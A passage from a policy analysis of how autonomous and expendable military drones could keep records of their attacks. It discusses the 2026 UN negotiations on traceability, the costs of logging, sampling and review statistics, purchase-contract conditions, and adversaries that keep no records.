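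The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken international humanitarian law. It does not include a duty to log anything, so an army could comply even if its drones kept no records for investigators to examine.

Some of the draft's other measures would indirectly produce useful records. The draft says states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and somebody would presumably have to write those limits down in a mission file. It also says states should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, which requires tracking software versions. However, the draft suggests self-destruct mechanisms to keep weapons under control. A drone that destroys itself after losing contact is less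 likely to kill a passer-by, but it may also destroy the log that investigators would need.

The UN disarmament office's page for the group's meetings lists further drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026 (UNODA, 2026). By the final week of talks, the text required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and these words caused one of the week's main disputes. The UN's machine-made transcripts of the sessions are not official records and contain obvious errors, but the positions in them are clear.

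According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia's delegate objected on 2 September that nobody had explained what "traceability" and "explainability" meant or how they would apply in practice. He offered to work on definitions. Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the terms. He argued that other paragraphs of the draft required individual accountability and effective investigation, and that states cannot achieve either after a weapon has operated unless its makers have built in traceability and explainability.

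That afternoon the British delegate said her government understood "traceable" in its usual technical sense, as being able to track and reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. The word, she said, is "not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker". According to the United Nations transcript, she considered this so close to explainability that the text should refer only to explainability. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep both words.

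Britain was right about the usual meaning, which is also roughly the Pentagon's. But a system can be explainable without being traceable. With a copy of a recognition model, engineers can explain years later how it tends to classify vans. To find out what the model did in a particular attack, they also need the inputs and settings recorded at the time, which a weapon could fail to keep even if its model is explainable in general. If the text could keep only one of the two words, investigators would have more reason to choose "traceable".

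The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", the opposite of what Britain had suggested. The United States preferred to delete the whole sub-paragraph but was willing to keep working on the terms. Israel also supported deletion, and objected to "traceable" in particular because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to international humanitarian law. This objection has some force, since that body of law does not expressly require any weapon to record its own use, and including the word would therefore add a new requirement.

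Pakistan's delegate replied that he did not see how accountability was possible without traceability, and Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also opposed deletion, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. If he meant that the weapon itself must keep a record, his claim is too broad. Orders, warnings and mission files can sometimes be enough for accountability, though they rarely show why a weapon hit what it did. The chair set the paragraph aside unresolved while six delegations were still waiting to speak.

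The same revision also removed the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action from the paragraph on internal mechanisms, a change that drew less attention and may matter more. Russia had called the paragraph interference in domestic affairs and asked the group to delete it. Pakistan had answered that the word "internal" left every state free to choose its own procedure. Presenting the new draft, the chair said that the paragraph now contained only what was essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. The British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer made clear what the mechanisms were for, and suggested adding "addressing".

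Delegates also argued over the verb. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it did not think the sentence reflected an existing legal obligation. Russia wanted "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must". Being able to trace a weapon does not help if no one has to investigate. A firm duty to investigate would also give armed forces a reason to record more, because their investigators would keep finding that evidence was missing. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the four terms and the measures to promote accountability among the elements it asked states to preserve.

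The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in.

The description depends on what a weapon can do, and the chair said before the adoption that the weapon's intended purpose is irrelevant. A Kargu-2 in Libya would therefore probably count even if a person was steering it, and so would the Zaporizhzhia drones if they worked as Ukrainian officials described. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, a weapon that itself decides which objects in a class to attack is not exempt just because people chose the class. Classifying a weapon may therefore not require a log of any attack, though finding out whether an attack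 was unlawful might.

The words "operating together" complicate record-keeping. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another system may confirm it and a third may fire, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. In that case, a log kept only on the weapon would not record the target's identification. The audit trail would have to show which components took part in each attack, with times taken from a common clock.

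A week after the adoption, the chair summarised the agreed elements for the committee preparing the treaty's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he mentioned measures to make the use and effects of these weapons understandable, and measures on responsibility and accountability, but neither traceability nor investigation. This does not prove that the group deleted those words, since a short summary can omit words that remain in the text. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

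Even a strongly worded text would not have been legally binding. The group's task was to formulate elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Outside investigators would need some of that material to replay an attack, so a state that shared Turkey's view could accept every element and still prevent them from checking its account by withholding the material.

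Austria wanted the November 2026 review conference to authorise negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, and warned that another mandate merely to talk would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Governments agreed to more talks but set no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, an outcome much closer to Russia's position. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Each state therefore still decides whether its autonomous weapons keep a log.

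## Requirements for cheap expendable platforms

A government that wants its weapons to keep logs has to decide whether a $500 drone that can kill should have the same recording duty as an aircraft worth millions. A signing chip and a small memory card, enough for a basic log, would add about 4% to the price of such a drone. Losing the log is a bigger problem than the added cost, because an expendable drone usually destroys its log or leaves it with the enemy.

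The Pentagon is buying one-way attack drones in large numbers, in four phases, under its Drone Dominance Program. It originally planned for orders to grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000 while the price fell from $5,000 each to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). Owen West (2026), who now runs the Pentagon's project to create an autonomous warfare command, told the Senate that the aim was to buy more than 200,000 by January 2028.

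S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) fixes the second-phase price at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for one that attacks in and around buildings. The Pentagon expects to order 30,000 of each. A chip and a card in all 60,000 would cost roughly $1 million, or 0.4% of the $240 million price. The request requires every drone to have a wireless command link, but it also lists automatic target recognition and software that continues the mission after the link breaks as features that may distinguish one drone from another.

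### The same duty for every weapon

Gubrud and Altmann come closest to supporting a single rule for all weapons. Their scheme for sealing the record of each attack covers every remotely operated weapon, including cheap ones, although they assume that the costs "are not excessive". The case for a single rule is that families have the same questions whether a $500 drone or a large aircraft killed their relative. A single rule also gives manufacturers no threshold to design around.

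Gubrud and Altmann would not accept cheap equipment as an excuse. If a weapon doesn't give the commander enough information to tell civilians from combatants, they want the commander to hold fire. A drone with a poor camera would therefore have fewer permitted uses.

The same equipment requirement for every platform would suit few of them. A $4,000 protected recorder would cost more than the $3,500 drone that carried it. If lawmakers set the requirement low enough for a $500 drone, a $20 million aircraft could comply by saving a few kilobytes. Gubrud and Altmann also want inspectors to visit every registered weapon periodically. At ten minutes per drone, one inspector would need about 17 working years to visit 200,000 drones once, and many would be destroyed in use before the inspector reached them.

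A single rule is more workable if it specifies what information a record must contain, such as who chose the target, and lets the equipment vary.

### An exemption for the cheapest

Aviation law already exempts light aircraft from carrying recorders. For weapons, an exemption by price or weight is so far only a theoretical option, although the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from its description of autonomous weapons.

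The best argument for an exemption is the burden on small companies. In the second phase of the American programme, a company must deliver 120 drones before it can compete for a larger order. At $3,500 each, those drones bring in $420,000. If designing and testing a recorder cost $200,000, as in the earlier example, it would use up nearly half of that. On a later order of 4,000 drones, the same work would cost $50 per drone. But this argument supports exempting small first batches, whatever the price of the drone.

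Price is a poor guide to how much harm a drone can do. The $4,500 drone carries a warhead of at least 2 kg and attacks targets up to about 20 km away. A $3,000 threshold would have covered the drones in the first phase of the programme but exempted those in the last, which should be more capable. Sellers could also argue about which parts count toward the price. S2MARTS prices the munition separately at $3,250, so the same close-quarters weapon costs $3,500 without the munition or $6,750 with it.

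Exempting every drone that the military calls attritable would not help either. Milonas and colleagues found that the Pentagon had set no general service life or reliability standard for that label. They also cite a list of requirements from the US Air Force's Air University under which attritable systems would number in the hundreds of thousands, so this exemption could cover most of the armed drones in a war.

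### Duties that grow with harm and autonomy

The EU's AI Act scales its requirements for civilian systems to risk, and a government could do the same for weapons. It would then require the most recording from drones that select their own targets, because a drone's decision record may be the only evidence of why it struck a particular truck. When a pilot flies the drone, she can explain what she saw, and her control station has the video. Recording requirements should also rise with the possible harm, which a regulator should assess for the whole launch, because one operator can release 20 small drones that together do more damage than any one of them could.

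Someone would have to grade each weapon, and others could dispute the grades. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. Makers and armies would have reason to argue for the lower grade. The right grade can also change during a flight, if jamming breaks the link between a drone and the pilot steering it and the drone continues alone.

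Gubrud and Altmann suggest classifying weapons by which functions of an attack they perform without human action, such as acquiring, identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon that performs any of these functions may count as autonomous, and one that performs all of them is fully autonomous. They also warn that making a partly autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. The grade should therefore depend on the highest level of autonomy the installed software allows, even if the crew has switched it off. Some drones would then record more than they needed to, but 50 decision records take up only 10 kB.

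### Recording at the launcher, the release and the batch

The fourth answer is to shift most of the record-keeping duty from the vehicle to things that survive the attack. Gubrud and Altmann put their main record at the operator's console. A buyer could extend the idea to software releases and production batches without waiting for a treaty.

The launcher is the easiest place to start logging. S2MARTS requires one reusable set of control equipment for every 20 drones, or 3,000 sets for 60,000 drones. A $120 memory card in each set would cost $6 per drone and could hold compressed video from about 680 flights.

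A maker installs each software release on many drones at once, so a single deposit of the recognition model, its settings and its test results covers every drone that carries the release. The second phase should end with about ten winning entries. Even if each had a new release every week, the makers would file only about 520 deposits a year.

A batch record lists the parts in a group of drones that left the factory together. If a camera from one supplier fogs in the cold, the record shows which other drones have the same camera. The American terms already require applicants to submit a bill of materials, and they divide each order into two equal deliveries.

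This approach does not reveal what a particular drone detected after it lost contact, and it works less well when the software changes quickly. Owen West told the Senate that the winning companies revise their drones weekly or monthly. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that a small change to a model's training data can significantly alter the model's behaviour, and that testing a version can take longer than producing the next one. The deposit might then contain a model but no finished test results. Investigators could still test that model after a death, but the officer deciding whether to launch would know little about its errors.

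The third and fourth answers work best together. Every weapon, whatever its price, would have records of its launch, software and batch, and weapons with more autonomy would record more in flight.

### A specification for three machines

The table applies that combination to three drones.

| | Unarmed survey drone | Piloted attack drone with automatic final guidance | One-way drone that selects its own target |
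|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Route, operator's name, software version, settings, battery charge | The same, plus who ordered the attack, permitted targets and area, lock-on settings | The same, plus target classes, confidence threshold, search time, estimate of civilian traffic, recent error reports, copy of the model |
| During flight | On the drone: flight log, decision records, images around triggers | At the station: video, commands, image at the moment of lock, time of any link loss. On the drone: decision records | On the drone: encrypted and signed decision records. By radio, if it has one: the final choice, then a small image |
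| Afterwards | Copy of the log after an injury, complaint or near miss | Files from every flight, including misses; footage from a second drone; comparison of the object locked with the object hit | List of every launch and every missing drone; search for the impact site; any wreckage |
| Questions that may stay open | What happened in the last moments, if nobody finds the drone | Why the drone hit something else after losing its link; whether the intelligence was sound | What the drone recognised, what it rejected, and sometimes whether it killed anyone |

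A survey drone normally returns, so an ordinary memory card meets most of its logging needs. If an army uses the drone's pictures to choose a target, those pictures belong in the audit trail of the attack, even though the drone was unarmed and may have landed hours earlier.

Drones that can carry out part of an attack by themselves are already common. Ukraine uses them because Russian jamming disrupts the links that pilots depend on, according to *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026). Suppose a pilot locks onto a truck from 300 metres and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, so the software steers for the last ten seconds. If jamming cuts the video after two seconds, the station has the image of the truck but not the final eight seconds, in which a car overtakes the truck and the drone hits the car.

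The record would show that the pilot chose the truck. A second drone's footage might show the car getting in the way, but not whether the tracking software had switched to it. Tests of the same software release could show how often it switches when one vehicle passes another. Gubrud and Altmann would also require one deliberate action to select a target whenever there is more than one candidate, and another to begin the attack. If the log recorded each action separately, investigators could tell a mistaken selection from a mistaken launch.

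For the third machine, the copy of the model is useful only if the drone doesn't retrain its model in flight. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. If this rule also covered changes to the recognition model, investigators could be confident that the copy they tested matched the model the drone had used.

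If the drone has a radio, it should send the record of its final choice first. Even a slow link can send that record almost instantly, but a 20 kB image takes 16 seconds at 10 kbit/s, and the drone may have exploded by then. At 250 kbit/s, the image takes 0.64 seconds.

A drone without a radio leaves the most questions unanswered, and no affordable recorder would change that. An army could compensate by restricting how it uses such drones, for example by allowing only short searches in places where reconnaissance has just found no civilians. Officers who wanted fewer restrictions would then have a reason to ask for drones that transmit a record of their decisions.

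Some opponents of these weapons would not accept any specification. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, holds in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In the statement, the coalition welcomes measures that help users understand a weapon but does not ask for recorders. Better records would not resolve its objection to the lack of human control during the attack itself.

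### Fitting recorders to only some drones

Could an army save money by putting recorders on a sample? Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of flights, independently each time. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* recorded flights is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of revealing the fault at least once reaches 95% when *n* is at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1, which means 299 equipped flights. If the army recovers only one record in ten, the chance that a given equipped flight reveals the fault falls to 0.1%, and reaching 95% takes about 2,995 equipped flights.

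Test programmes for cheap drones are often much smaller. According to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, 25 companies flew roughly 800 sorties in two weeks at the first American fly-off, an average of about 32 each. The table assumes a readable record from every flight.

| Recorded flights | Chance of seeing a 1% fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 20, the minimum number of drones each company uses up in the second phase's qualifying event | 18% |
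| 32, the average per company in the first fly-off | 28% |
| 120, if each drone in the production test flew once | 70% |
| 299 | 95% |

One sighting may not be enough to understand a fault, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times requires about 630 flights. A rarer fault, occurring in one flight per thousand, would still happen about 200 times across 200,000 one-way drones. At a recovery rate of one in ten, an army would need nearly 30,000 equipped flights for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

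How much money sampling saves depends on the recorder. For an order of 4,000 drones at $3,500 each, putting a chip and a card in every drone would cost about $70,000. Fitting them to only 299 would save $64,000 on a $14 million order, too little to justify the lost evidence. Protected recorders would cost $16 million for all 4,000 drones, more than the drones themselves, but $1.2 million for 299. It therefore makes sense to record decisions on every drone and fit only a sample with expensive features, such as crash protection or full video recording.

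The calculation also assumes that the recovered records are typical, which they probably are not. A drone that fails to explode is much more likely to leave a readable card than one that mistakes a bus for a truck and destroys it, so the sample would contain many faulty fuses and few wrong targets. Training flights can correct some of this bias. Under the S2MARTS terms, an order of 4,000 drones comes with at least 600 training payloads, so the army could fly 299 recorded missions without destroying the recorder. But a training range has little of the traffic, smoke and jamming that cause mistakes in a city.

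Crews should not know which drones have the better recorders, or they may choose the others for doubtful missions. The factory could assign the recorders at random and put dummies of the same weight in the remaining drones.

Even a well-designed sample of flight records is unlikely to explain a particular death. Suppose 2,995 of the 4,000 drones carry recorders and the army recovers one record in ten. If a drone from this order kills a woman in her car, there is about a 7.5% chance that investigators have its record. Records from other flights might show that the software mistakes 1% of cars for military vehicles, which would help the engineers and may prove that a commander had been warned. But without the record from the drone that killed her, investigators would not know whether that error caused her death or whether someone had entered the wrong search area.

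### Reading a million flights

People also have to review the records. Reviewing a million flights at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours. Ten minutes is enough for a first look but far too little for a disputed strike. A large army therefore needs software to choose which flights people review, and that software will make errors too.

Suppose 1,000 of the million flights involved a serious mistake. The screening software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other flights, so it would send 900 real mistakes and 19,980 false alarms for human review. One person would need about 21 months to review them all. A small team could manage this, but reviewers who see 22 harmless flights for every bad one may start approving flights without much thought.

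The 100 missed cases are harder to deal with because they are hidden among about 979,000 unflagged flights. If the army checked 5,000 of those flights at random, which would take one person about five months, it would find half a missed case on average. Random checks of this size can show that the software isn't missing thousands of mistakes, but they will rarely find any particular mistake.

The screening software should also differ from the software on the drone. If both use the same recognition model and the drone mistakes a bus for a truck, the screening software will make the same mistake, and the flight will pass as a success. Reports from hospitals, residents and journalists do not depend on that model. An army could search its records by time and place whenever such a report arrived, without waiting for the software to flag the flight.

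### Conditions in the purchase contract

The buyer of 60,000 drones can require records in the contract, without a new law. Goussac and Boulanin argue that armed forces should turn principles such as traceability into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids, because suppliers may find it hard to add them later. They also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including documentation and testing protocols, and to remain able to check suppliers' claims independently. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish how states that are buying faster are carrying out their existing commitments, so their argument is based on how contracts work, not on measured results.

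A buyer can strongly enforce the requirements it cares about, as the American terms show. A company that fails to deliver all 120 test drones on time is removed from the competition and receives no payment for them. Late delivery of a main order cuts the price by 20%. Live output of video and telemetry from the control equipment is only "preferred", for test and evaluation.

A buyer that wanted usable records could add conditions such as these:

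1. The supplier publishes the log format and provides a free tool for reading it.
2. Before each software release, the supplier deposits the model, the settings and whatever test results exist.
3. After the qualifying flights, the supplier hands over a readable decision log for each one, and the test range compares the logs with its own tracking data.
4. The buyer crashes, jams and cuts the power to a few drones from each batch, then counts how many logs survive.
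5. The buyer withholds part of the payment if too many logs are missing or wrong.

If the last condition used the existing 20% penalty, a company with an order for 4,000 drones at $3,500 each would risk losing $2.8 million, about 40 times the cost of the chips and cards.

The United States is also centralizing its purchasing, which would make a common standard easier to impose. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by October 2027. The deadline for discussing its purchasing powers with Congress is the end of December 2026, according to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the first large contracts don't include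 the recording conditions, the command may inherit tens of thousands of drones bought without them.

However, the Pentagon is the buyer and would also have to answer for a bad attack. It has little reason to pay for evidence against itself, and it can waive any condition in its own contracts. A June 2026 presidential memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also orders an update of Directive 3000.09. Senator Gallego (2026) has asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Congress could tie drone funding to the recording conditions, so that the Pentagon could not waive them on its own.

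Wood and Hamilton would address the time pressure differently, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when a weapon is nearly finished. The advisers could help engineers decide early what a drone should log. But companies could choose whether to follow the advice, and Wood and Hamilton present the lack of added oversight as an advantage. A company in a hurry could ignore a recommendation to record more, so the advisers could supplement a contract condition but not replace it.

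Contracts also don't cover drones that an army acquires outside normal procurement. Goussac and Boulanin describe how Ukraine adapted commercial drones and received others as donations early in the war. The army can still require records at the control station for such drones, because its own crews run the station.

### An enemy that keeps no records

An army may object that its enemy will not accept the same burden, and no treaty is likely to change this soon. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at the November 2026 review conference Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*.

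Recording alone costs little, and encryption reduces what an enemy can learn from a captured log. The more serious disadvantage is that logs expose the army that keeps them to more scrutiny. Suppose each side's drones kill civilians in ten attacks, but only one side keeps logs. That side has ten files that courts and journalists can demand, while the other has none to hand over, so the more careful army could look like the worse offender.

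An army's duties under international humanitarian law do not depend on whether its enemy obeys them. Records can also help the army find faults in its own drones, and a fault affecting 1% of 200,000 drones would spoil 2,000 attacks. Gubrud and Altmann add that a state with sealed records can refute false accusations and may encourage others to comply. Refuting accusations is plausible if the state seals a record of every launch before anyone complains, but few outsiders will believe it if it publishes only the recordings that clear it. Russia's conduct at the conference gives little reason to hope that others will be encouraged to comply.

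Investigators of an enemy attack need wreckage, radar tracks, witnesses and video from the ground, because an army's own logs cover only its own attacks. The batch is useful here too, because even a state that keeps no logs buys parts from companies that keep sales records. The drones in Zaporizhzhia carried commercial computers, and if a serial number survives, the manufacturer may be able to name the distributor that bought the part. The distributor's sales records could then lead to the company that supplied the weapons factory, although they would not identify the officer who ordered the launch.
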